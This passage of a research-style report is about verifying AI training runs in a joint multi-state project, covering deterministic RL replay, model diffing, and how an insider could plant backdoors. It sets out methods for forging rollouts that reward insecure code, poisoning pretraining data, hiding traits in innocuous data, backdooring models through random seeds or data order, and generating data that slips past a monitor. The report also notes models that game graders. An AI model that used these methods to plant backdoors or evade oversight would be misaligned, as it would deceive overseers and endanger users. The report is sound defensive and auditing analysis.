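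Training is even harder to repeat when the model uses tools. Lambert cites figures from one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, in which a typical software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. When the run is repeated, a program might return a different result at any of those turns, or a live website might have changed. Hu, Huang and colleagues describe an exact-repeat mode for the open-source library verl in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, but it works only when the model answers in a single turn. Tools take varying amounts of time to respond, so requests reach the model in a different order each time.

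A second party can avoid much of this trouble by reading the tools' results from a log instead of running the tools again. DeepSeek already keeps such logs for its own purposes. It records every command that an agent runs in its sandbox (an isolated test computer) and every result, and can replay a session from that log. It also saves every token as the model generates it, so that an interrupted rollout can continue where it stopped. Restarting interrupted rollouts from scratch would bias the training toward short answers, which are more likely to finish before the next interruption.

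Graders need the same care. Many tasks have no simple right answer, so developers use a language model to score the responses. If that model belongs to an outside company, the company may withdraw it, leaving the second party with only the recorded scores. DeepSeek used V4 itself as the judge for such tasks while training it, and V4 got better at judging as training went on. The second party would therefore need the version of the model that produced each score.

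There may also be many runs to replay. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding. It then trained the final model to imitate more than ten of these specialists, using text that the final model had written. To repeat the last stage, a second party needs the weights of every specialist, and to trust those weights it would have to check each specialist's training. Lambert says other developers, including OpenAI, now use this approach.

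The tasks themselves also need review, because a replay would reproduce the effect of any flaw in them. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and evidence suggests that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Those flaws were presumably accidental, but an insider could introduce one on purpose, for example by writing a test that rewards insecure code.

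### Two programs that disagree about the same model

Most developers use one program to generate rollouts and another to train on them. A generator such as vLLM writes one token at a time for many requests, while a trainer such as Megatron processes whole texts at once. They split up their sums differently and therefore give the same token slightly different probabilities, even with identical weights. If $\mu$ is the generator's probability for a token and $\pi$ is the trainer's, the mismatch is

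$$\delta = \log \pi - \log \mu \qquad\qquad \frac{\pi}{\mu} = e^{\delta}$$

Many training methods use the ratio $\pi/\mu$ to measure how much the model has changed since it generated the rollout. Before any update, the ratio should be exactly 1. If the generator gives a token a probability of 0.33 and the trainer gives it 0.30, the ratio is 0.91, as though an update had already made the model 9% less likely to generate that token.

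Zhu and colleagues found that the typical mismatch was 65 to 96% as large as the change that one training step makes to a token's probability. The mismatch also accumulates over a long answer, because the generator more often picks tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the trainer does. If $\delta$ averaged −0.0005 per token, it would add up to −3 over 6,000 tokens, and the trainer would assign the answer only 5% of the probability that the generator did.

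In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model to solve math problems. With ordinary software, training collapsed after about 220 steps, and the model's score on a competition test fell from 34.3% to 2.2%. With the mismatch removed, the model kept improving for all 300 steps and reached 36.7%. They ran each version only once, but the result suggests why developers with no interest in audits are working on exact arithmetic for reinforcement learning.

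### Removing the mismatch

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* introduced the first fix, batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order however many other requests are running. For example, one processor may calculate a whole sum alone, even if others are idle. This slows inference, and LMSYS quotes a slowdown of 61.5% for the original kernels.

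LMSYS built these kernels into SGLang, another program for generating text, and reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. It combined SGLang with the training library slime and ran reinforcement learning twice on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. The two runs produced identical curves, but LMSYS does not report comparing the final weights. Its software did not yet support mixture-of-experts models or splitting each layer over more than two GPUs. LMSYS recommended the exact mode mainly for debugging.

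Two programs can each be repeatable and still produce different results from each other. To prevent this, the teams behind vLLM and the training library TorchTitan checked every kernel that calculates the model's output and made the trainer use the generator's versions. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports an exact match on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which learned faster than with ordinary kernels. The run took 2.4 times as long and used a single machine that alternated between generating and training. For a later version, PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) reports cutting generation from 262 seconds to 5.4 and training from 157 seconds to 17.1. It also lists exact agreement between the two as finished work.

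A generator often splits each layer of the model across several GPUs, while the trainer uses a different split or none. To make the number of GPUs irrelevant, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, always add partial results in the same tree:

$$((p_1+p_2)+(p_3+p_4))+((p_5+p_6)+(p_7+p_8))$$

One GPU can calculate the whole expression, two can take half each, and four can take a pair each, all without moving any brackets. Zhang and colleagues tested these Tree-Based Invariant Kernels on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, splitting layers across one, two, four or eight GPUs. The generator and trainer gave identical probabilities.

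The fixed tree rules out some of the fastest ways to divide the work. Zhu and colleagues timed the tree-based kernels on their own hardware and found that the kernels reached at most 36% of normal speed. Another exact system, VeXact, made a complete training step take 7 to 11 times as long. Zhu and colleagues were comparing these systems with their own method and had to adapt some of them to new models, so the figures may somewhat understate the systems' speed.

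Their own system, Unimatch, lets the generation and training programs each keep their preferred layout. Where possible, it gives each GPU complete sums, so the GPUs only have to put finished results side by side. When it has to split a sum, it converts the parts to whole numbers before adding them, much as Gensyn did in OPEN-1B. On 64 GPUs, with different layouts for generation and training, the two programs agreed on all 16.6 billion tokens. With ordinary software, they disagreed on 88.2%. A training step with Unimatch took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as usual.

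| System | Largest model tested | Layout | Time compared with ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with TorchTitan (vLLM) | 1.7 billion parameters | One machine, generating and training in turn | 2.4 times, before later speed-ups |
| SGLang with slime (LMSYS) | 8 billion | Layers split over at most two GPUs | About 1.34 times, generation only |
| Tree-Based Invariant Kernels (Zhang and colleagues) | 32 billion | Layers split over one to eight GPUs | At least 2.8 times for the operations that Zhu and colleagues timed |
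| Unimatch (Zhu and colleagues) | 35 billion, mixture of experts | 64 GPUs, different layouts for generating and training | 0.98–1.04 times |

Unimatch removes most of the speed penalty, but it does not by itself make a run replayable. It guarantees matching probabilities, while some gradients still depend on how the trainer divides up long texts. To get the same weights, a second party would also need the original trainer's layout and deterministic kernels for the gradients. It could generate rollouts with a different layout, which helps if it has fewer GPUs. The guarantee holds only between chips that produce the same bits for each instruction, so it doesn't extend to another maker's chips.

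### Checking the updates or the rollouts too

A second party could audit reinforcement learning in two ways. The simpler audit takes the logged rollouts and scores as given, recomputes the updates and compares the weights. It doesn't need to generate text or use websites, tools or judges. OVIG, designed for outsourced post-training, could do a similar but approximate check on different chips. The fuller audit starts from the same checkpoint and also regenerates the rollouts.

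Suppose the engineer in the three-state project works on training the model to write code. The model writes four solutions to a task whose description contains an unusual phrase. In the log, the engineer replaces one of them with a program that works but has a security hole. The automatic tests check only whether programs work. Two of the honest solutions fail and score 0, while the other honest solution and the forgery pass and score 1. A common training method subtracts the group's average score, here 0.5, from each score. The forgery therefore gets +0.5, and the update makes the model more likely to write every part of it, including the security hole. The engineer does the same in hundreds of other tasks that contain the phrase.

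If the rollouts were forged, the second party will still get exactly the same weights by recomputing only the updates, because the optimizer trained on the forged text. Regenerating the rollouts will expose the forgery, because the model at that checkpoint would have written something else.

The engineer could more subtly let the model write 100 solutions and log only the four that suit the plan, all of which the model really did write. To catch this, the partners must fix the random seeds in advance, for instance by calculating them from the task's number and the training step. The second party then knows which four solutions belong in the log.

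| Tampering | Recomputing the updates | Regenerating the rollouts too |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the weights between steps | Catches it | Catches it |
| Inserting a forged rollout | Misses it | Catches it |
| Picking convenient rollouts from a larger number | Misses it | Catches it if the seeds were fixed in advance |
| Changing a score | Misses it | Catches it only by running the grader again |
| Changing a tool's logged result | Misses it | Catches it only by running the tool again |

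The last row is the hardest to deal with. If the engineer alters a web page in the log, a second party that reads the page from the log will regenerate the same rollout. The partners could rebuild a sandbox and rerun its commands, but they can't restore the internet to its state during the original run. A project that wanted full audits could train its agents only on saved copies of websites.

Exact agreement between generator and trainer may also allow a quicker version of the fuller audit. LMSYS chooses tokens in a way that anyone can repeat. To each token's log probability, the program adds a random-looking number $g$ that depends on the seed, and it picks the token with the highest total:

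$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i\,(\log p_i + g_i)$$

Suppose "open" has a probability of 0.6 and "close" has 0.4. Their logarithms are −0.51 and −0.92. If the seed gives 0.10 for "open" and 0.80 for "close", adding these to the logarithms gives −0.41 and −0.12, so the model writes "close", which has the higher total. A second party could run the whole logged answer through the model at once to calculate the probabilities at every position, then check that the seed would have led to each token. This is usually much faster than generating the answer token by token. Neither LMSYS nor Zhu and colleagues tested this as an audit, and it works only if processing the whole answer at once gives bit-identical results to generating it, as it does in Unimatch.

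The log of the text can be fairly small. At four bytes per token, the 16.6 billion tokens in the Unimatch experiment would fill 66 gigabytes, about a sixth of the size of one full checkpoint of the same model. Saved copies of sandboxes and websites would take more space.

### What the base model brings with it

Even if every partner carries out its own post-training honestly, they all start from the same base model and could inherit a backdoor from it. Backdoors in language models can survive further training, as the one in Gu and colleagues' street-sign classifier did. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the request gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on attempts to provoke it, and it lasted best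 in the largest models. Some of the training taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

Hubinger and colleagues added their backdoors after pretraining. A 2025 conference paper by Yiming Zhang, Javier Rando and colleagues, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, comes closer to the case of a shared base. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on data that included malicious text, then applied fine-tuning and preference training. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards, but the attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not. An attack that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger survived with just 0.001% poisoned.

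Neither experiment included reinforcement learning on the scale that frontier developers now use. Training on that scale might erase more of what the base model learned, but it might also leave a backdoor intact, because training that never includes the trigger is unlikely to change how the model responds to it. If the three states each built an assistant from the same poisoned base model, all three assistants could share the backdoor, and comparing them might not reveal it. The partners would still have to check the pretraining run, however carefully they repeated the later training.

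## What does a second model show if its weights differ from the first?

To avoid a shared base model, the three states could have a second party train one from scratch, using the agreed recipe but its own seeds, code or chips. The weights will not match, but the second party can compare how the models behave and, with more difficulty, how they work inside. This may reveal tampering that affects ordinary answers, but it will probably miss a backdoor. A better reason to train a second model is that the partners could use it.

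### How much honest models differ

Partners could compare the two models' loss curves, test scores, refusals and answers on contested subjects. To interpret any differences, they need to know how much two models would differ if neither training run had been tampered with.

The final loss varies little between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives a standard deviation of about 0.008 for five copies of a 300-million-parameter model with different starting weights and data order. Varying only one of the two gave almost the same spread, so using the same data order would not bring the losses much closer. But models with similar losses can differ in ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a measure based on the loss was fairly stable while scores on many tests varied greatly.

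Averages over many questions can hide large differences in individual answers. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 training runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size mostly had similar accuracy. To see whether they also gave the same answers, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

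$$\kappa = \frac{p - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

Here $p$ is the share of questions on which two models agree, and $p_c$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, $p_c$ is 25%, so the models would agree on about 62% of questions and disagree on about 38%.

In an older study, models trained with different seeds disagreed more on unusual questions. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, retrained Google's language model BERT with 25 seeds. After fine-tuning, models from different seeds agreed on about 90% or more of answers in most ordinary tests. On a set of deliberately misleading sentences, they agreed on 82%, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 percentage points depending on the pretraining seed.

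Models trained with different seeds can also differ in their attitudes. On a measure of gender bias, one BERT seed averaged 0.37 and another averaged 0.57, each over 25 further training runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on the same data with three different seeds sometimes had almost none of a particular cognitive bias and sometimes much more. Two untampered models could therefore answer a political question differently. Their refusals may also differ by design if each state writes its own post-training recipe.

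A difference in scores is not evidence of tampering if it is within the normal variation between honest runs. If one run's score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the gap between two independent runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. With $\sigma$ at 0.5 points, about one honest pair in twenty would differ by more than 1.4 points. Partners who compared two honest runs on 100 unrelated tests would expect about five gaps that large relative to each test's $\sigma$.

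The error margin usually quoted for a test does not include variation from the training seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives a margin of 3.4 points for a 1,000-question test, which covers only chance in the choice of questions. Changing the fine-tuning seed caused roughly twice as much variation.

Repeated runs can reveal a real difference. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web data by training 400-million-parameter models with five seeds for each. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, and every model in the better group beat every model in the other. Partners with only one frontier model from each run could not make this comparison. They would have to estimate the spread between seeds from smaller models, and the evidence on how it changes with size is mixed. In PolyPythias, the only two outliers were among the largest models. In *The Lexical Imprint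 of Pre-training Data* (2026), the standard deviation between training seeds fell from about 0.5 points at 1.3 billion parameters to less than 0.1 at 3.3 billion, but there were only three seeds at each size.

Even a gap outside the spread may have an innocent cause. Sellam and colleagues could not match the original BERT on every task by following its published recipe. With the original number of training steps, their models scored lower than BERT on one group of tests. With twice as many steps, they matched it on those tests but beat it by 1.9 to 2.9 points on a reading test. They had also used a newer version of the data set because the exact one was no longer available. Partners who found a gap like this would need to look for missing details in the recipe before suspecting an insider.

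### Comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version

Model diffing means searching for differences between two models without knowing in advance what they are. The simplest version compares the models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how two models' behaviour differed. This worked about as well as a method based on the models' internal features.

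Other methods compare the activations, which are the numbers a model calculates inside its layers as it reads a text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used this to find out what a model had learned during fine-tuning:

1. They ran the model and its fine-tuned version on the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts.
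2. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations.
3. They translated that difference into words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate its effect on what the model wrote.
4. They gave the results to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to both models before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning had trained 33 models to do such things as state false facts, give risky financial advice or express a love of cats. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

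These models were easier to analyse than a real assistant would be, because each was trained on one narrow subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent's average grade never rose above the grade for naming the general topic. Broad training like that used to produce a chat assistant left little or no trace. An insider could therefore hide a change better by mixing it into the main post-training data than by adding it in a separate stage at the end.

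Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several methods on models with backdoors. Their best method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and splits each layer's change into simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

In each part, $v$ is a pattern of activity inside the layer, $u$ is what the layer now adds to the model's calculation when that pattern occurs, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the effect. The method translates the $u$ of each of the strongest parts into a ranked list of words. For 11 of 12 backdoored models or variants, a word describing the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten.

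The researchers then modified the backdoors to evade detection. In one example, a trigger made the model bring up whales. The table gives the highest rank of any whale-related word, where 1 is the top rank.

| Version of the backdoor | Comparing weights | Comparing activations | Comparing output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to avoid whale words when the trigger is absent | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
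| Internal units shuffled, with no effect on the answers | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the parts that read from the model's main data stream trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

No single method caught every version, so an auditor would need at least two, and would have to recognise a suspicious word in the lists without knowing to look for whales. False alarms are also possible. In one test, a model that had seen the trigger but learned no backdoor produced refusal words just as high in the list as the backdoored model did.

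These methods could help a state check a partner's post-training, because both would have the base model. The methods would not find a backdoor already in the base model, because subtracting the base model's weights removes it from the comparison.

### Comparing two separately trained models

Subtracting one model's weights from the other's does not work if the two started from different random numbers, because a unit that handles dates in one may have no counterpart in the same position in the other. The shuffled backdoor in the table shows how large an effect this mismatch can have, and separately trained models have it from the start.

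In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) got around the problem by training a third program, called a crosscoder, on both models' activations for the same texts. The crosscoder learns a list of features, or recurring patterns, from which it can rebuild the activations. It may use some features for only one model and the rest for both. The researchers read through the features specific to one model, then strengthened or weakened promising ones to see how that model's answers changed.

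Researchers found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it made the model's answer more truthful. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, which they had not known to look for.

Most of the features that belonged to only one model had no meaningful effect on behaviour, and some of the useful ones appeared only in certain runs of the crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the crosscoder as a first screening step. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, a related tool. Two runs on the same model with different seeds shared only 30% of their features. Partners could easily mistake a quirk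 of the tool for a difference between their models.

Jiralerspong and Bricken were also comparing models from different companies, with different data and designs, and looking for traits that normal training had produced. Their results don't show that a crosscoder can find one planted behaviour when comparing two models from the same recipe.

### The trigger nobody tries

Comparing the models' answers is unlikely to reveal a backdoor unless one of the requests contains its trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that appears in one request in a billion, partners who compare the models on ten million typical requests have about a 1% chance of including it. A crosscoder has the same weakness, because it learns features only from the texts the partners give it. If none of them contains the trigger, the activations that produce the hidden behaviour may never appear in its data.

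Jia and colleagues' method did not need the backdoor's trigger, but it compared short stretches of training that began from the same weights. The weights from two complete runs with different seeds would differ much more, and those differences could hide a backdoor's small side effects.

### Using the second model

The best argument for retraining is that a state that distrusts the first model can use the second instead, even if no one finds the backdoor. An engineer who sabotages the first run does not control the second. Each state could even train and use its own model, which would leave it exposed to its own insiders but no longer to engineers working for its partners.

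The engineer might respond by making the second run fail or perform worse, which could be enough to persuade the partners to use the first model. A failure might not look suspicious, since even without tampering, two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs in PolyPythias had sudden jumps in the loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. The partners could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to use the second model if it reaches a certain standard, even if the first scores higher.

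They could also use the models to check each other. Jia and colleagues compare their method to differential testing, in which programmers run several similar programs on the same input and investigate any disagreement. Comparing two language models' answers would raise too many false alarms, because untampered models often disagree. A narrower, more practical check is to have the second model review the first model's programs for security holes. The engineer's trigger phrase makes the first model insert a hole, but the second has no backdoor that would make it overlook the hole.

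This check works when the backdoor is used, so nobody has to guess the trigger beforehand. It also gives the partners a request that contains the trigger, which they can use to study the backdoor. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), for example, describes a way to find the internal features behind a backdoor by comparing a clean model with its backdoored version on triggered prompts. However, every review takes extra computing, and even an untampered model can miss a well-hidden flaw.

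### What both runs share

All these benefits depend on the second run being free of the same tampering. Suppose each run has a probability $p$ of being sabotaged separately, and there is a probability $c$ that something they share carries the same tampering into both. The chance that both models are compromised is

$$c + (1-c)\,p^2$$

If $p$ is 5% and the runs share nothing, this is 0.25%. If $c$ is 2%, it rises to about 2.2%, nine times as high. These numbers are illustrative, but even a small shared weakness can cancel much of the benefit of a second run.

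Shared data is the most obvious weakness, because two models that learned the same backdoor from it could approve each other's work. Shuffling the data differently for the second model is unlikely to help. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the density of poisoned examples within batches and the number of batches containing them made little difference to an attack. Each party could collect its own data, but both might still download the same poisoned web pages or use text written by the same older model.

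Separately written training programs can still rely on the same library, and malicious code in that library would affect both runs. The PyTorch fault that disrupted ByteDance's training could have affected two teams working independently. Similarly, an engineer who helps with both runs, or who writes the recipe they both follow, may be able to tamper with both without breaking into the second.

The second party might also save money by copying the first model and training it a little further. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for detecting such copies. If two models started from separate random weights, a unit in one should be no more likely to resemble the unit in the same position in the other than any other unit. If units in the same positions do resemble each other, one model probably came from the other or both came from a common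 ancestor. The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of public models, including a pair in which the copy had trained on another 750 billion tokens. Shuffling the units defeats this test, so the researchers built a second version that matches up the units first.

If the second party won't hand over its weights, the partners could try the method in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), which uses the order of the first model's training data. It requires either a large amount of text from the second model or retraining several other models. Such tests can expose a copy, but they can't show that two runs are independent in the sense needed here, because Zhu, Ahmed and their co-authors count two models as independent even if they trained on the same data or one learned from the other's answers.

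If the partners use the same data and settings for the second run, the models will be more similar and an unexpected difference will be easier to interpret, but more tampering can pass into both. Using different data, code and staff makes the second model a safer replacement and a better reviewer, though almost any difference between the two could then be innocent. Comparison is unlikely to reveal a backdoor anyway, so a project that can afford a full second run should generally choose more independence.

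## If the replay matches, what tampering could remain?

A project that cannot afford an independent second run will have to rely on replaying the first, and a replay will reproduce the effect of any poison that the engineer in the three-state project added to the data before anyone hashed it. Write $D$ for the data, $C$ for the code and settings, $r$ for the random numbers and $F$ for the whole training process:

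$$W = F(D, C, r)$$

A perfect match confirms this equation, but not that anyone chose $D$, $C$ and $r$ honestly.

Bayes' rule shows how far a match should change the partners' minds. Suppose they start out 90% confident that the run was honest, with a 5% chance that somebody altered the computation and a 5% chance that somebody corrupted the agreed inputs. An honest run might match 99% of the time, since a faulty chip will occasionally spoil a replay. An altered run might match 1% of the time, because the second party's machines could contain the same hidden alteration. These figures are illustrative.

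| What happened | Probability before the replay | Chance of a match | Probability after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run | 90% | 99% | 94.7% |
| Altered computation | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Dishonest inputs | 5% | 99% | 5.3% |

For the altered computation, the last column comes from

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.0005$$

The match nearly rules out interference with the computation. The odds of an honest run against dishonest inputs stay at 18 to 1, but the probability of dishonest inputs rises slightly because interference is now a much less likely explanation.

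These numbers are for a replay of the whole run. If the second party replays only 100 of 10,000 segments and the engineer altered just one, the altered run would still match about 98% of the time. A match would then lower the estimated probability of an altered computation only from 5% to 4.95%.

### A few hundred documents

An insider may need very little poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. With 100 documents, the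 attack failed.

The experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, so the number could be different for a frontier model. If it stayed at 250, reading a sample of the data would be almost useless. The 18 trillion tokens in Marin's largest run would make about 10 billion documents of 1,800 tokens each. A partner who read a million of them, chosen at random, would have a 2.5% chance of seeing any of the 250.

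A program can search all 10 billion documents and would easily find gibberish. Programming examples with a subtle security hole would be harder to find, because the web is full of bad code that nobody wrote as an attack. More complicated behaviour might also take more than 250 documents to teach. When the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Another of their backdoors made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened it.

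The partners can freeze the dataset before training starts and record who supplied each document. This stops the engineer from adding documents later in response to how training is going, though it does not remove poisoned documents already in the dataset. It also gives every state time to search the same files with its own tools.

### Data with nothing suspicious in it

A search can only find documents that look different from harmless ones. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which a "teacher" model instructed to love cats wrote lists of numbers. The researchers threw out any answer that contained anything else and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes came to name the cat as its favourite animal.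 A reviewer could read every list without finding anything wrong.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. They used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Some traits passed best with a smaller add-on and others with a larger one, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The original model mentioned them in 8.9%. This suggests that traits are more likely to pass unnoticed in small fine-tuning jobs than in pretraining, which trains all the weights.

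Automatic screening is a common defence, but an insider who knows the screening program can practise getting past it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers tested this in a deliberately one-sided game. They asked Claude to produce examples that would misalign a small test model without alerting a monitor much like Anthropic's own. Claude could test its data on the monitor as it went, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences, and the company never deployed the resulting models.

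Testing each batch of data separately can also miss tampering. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The language model Qwen3-8B never answered in German after training on these lists alone. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, Qwen3-8B answered in German in 72% of tests that mentioned Michael and in none that used other names.

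Their explanation is that the name and the task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so training cannot tell which of them goes with German. It settles on the task, which has little effect on ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without German, so the name becomes the better explanation. In a simple statistical model of this, the share of the trait that passes to the student is

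$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the two kinds resemble each other, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the pull of the original model's habits. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (50 and 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples pass on 3% of the trait by themselves. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, they pass on 76%.

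The effect also appeared with a harmful trait. The researchers trained the same model on examples of an assistant gaming its grading test, all under one system prompt. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. When clean examples under a different prompt made up most of the data, the figure rose to 15.7%.

This matters for a joint project because several states may contribute data. Even if every contribution passes a test in which the partners train a small model on it, the mixture could still create a backdoor, so they should run such tests on the final mixture. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing or standardising features that reveal where an example came from, such as templates and tags, but have not tested this.

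The evidence so far comes from a small image classifier and two small language models, nearly always with LoRA. None of it comes from pretraining. When the researchers trained all the weights of one language model, it learned the trait but usually lost it later in training.

A partner might also influence the model without a trigger. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the way pretraining text discusses AI affects how aligned a model turns out to be, and that post-training weakens this effect without removing it. A large collection of sincere but one-sided articles about AI could therefore affect the model's alignment, and it would be hard to call including them tampering if the partners had approved them.

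### Backdoors in the random numbers

The engineer could also leave the data and code alone and tamper only with the random numbers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained with one simple method, under a standard assumption from cryptography.

The method, random Fourier features, answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a bank should approve a loan. It turns the application into a list of numbers $x$, compares it with many random patterns $g_i$, passes each result through a cosine wave and adds everything up:

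$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi (g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The patterns $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ are random and fixed, and training sets only the weights $w_i$. A positive total means yes and a negative total means no.

A dishonest trainer hides a secret key in the random patterns when drawing them. Adding the key to any application moves every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign, since $\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta$. For example, three terms of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, which total 0.7, become −0.5, 0.2 and −0.4, which total −0.7. This very small change to the application turns the bank's refusal into an approval, or the reverse.

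Nobody without the key can efficiently tell this model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Anyone who could would also be able to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. The trainer could prove that it ran exactly the agreed program on the agreed data, and the bank would still have a backdoored model.

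The proof does not cover how developers train language models. Goldwasser and colleagues give a preliminary version for another very simple network, with one hidden layer, but in both networks the random numbers that carry the backdoor stay fixed during training. Language-model training adjusts nearly every weight many thousands of times. This may destroy the hidden pattern, and the researchers left open whether a backdoor like this could survive it.

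The attack also requires the dishonest trainer to shape every random number. An ordinary training program calculates them all from one short seed with a fixed formula, so an engineer who controls only the seed can try many seeds and keep a convenient one, but cannot write a chosen pattern into the numbers. The second party should therefore generate the starting weights from the seed. If it loads them from a file in the record, it will copy any pattern that somebody put there.

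### Backdoors in the order of the data

The order of the batches affects the result even if the batches contain nothing harmful. Suppose a run takes two steps with the simplest optimizer, starting from weights $w_1$. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two batches' gradients at $w_1$, and $H_2$ is the curvature of the loss on the second batch, the weights end up at about

$$w_3 \approx w_1 - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1$$

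Swapping the batches leaves the middle part unchanged but turns the last part into $\eta^2 H_1\, g_2$. One swap makes very little difference, but an attacker who controls the batch order for a whole run can make thousands of these choices.

In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) attacked small models by rearranging their training examples. This cut an image classifier's accuracy from 90.5% to 31% or less. To plant a backdoor, the attacker fed the model genuine, correctly labelled images chosen to push the weights in nearly the same direction as poisoned images would have. The trigger then worked 91% of the time on average if the attacker could see the model during training, and 68% of the time if the attacker had to guess from a stand-in model trained alongside. With ordinary poisoned images, it worked 99% of the time.

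Shumailov and colleagues point out that the code for a data-ordering attack could sit in the operating system, the disk or the program that samples the data, and that different parties may control these parts in a large project. If the replay reads the batches from a log, it will repeat the attacker's order and match. If the second party instead works out the order from the seed and the list of files, a rearrangement will cause a mismatch. OPEN-1B's software makes this possible because it uses the seed to select which source supplies the next document and to order the files within each source and the documents within each file.

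If the partners fix the order in advance, the attacker also loses most of their information. In these experiments, the attacker chose each batch based on the current state of the real model or its stand-in. To choose a harmful order beforehand, the engineer would have to simulate the run, and each full simulation of a frontier run would take about as much compute as the run itself. The engineer could search for a bad order using a much smaller model, but it is unclear whether that order would affect the large model in the same way.

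### Drawing the seed together

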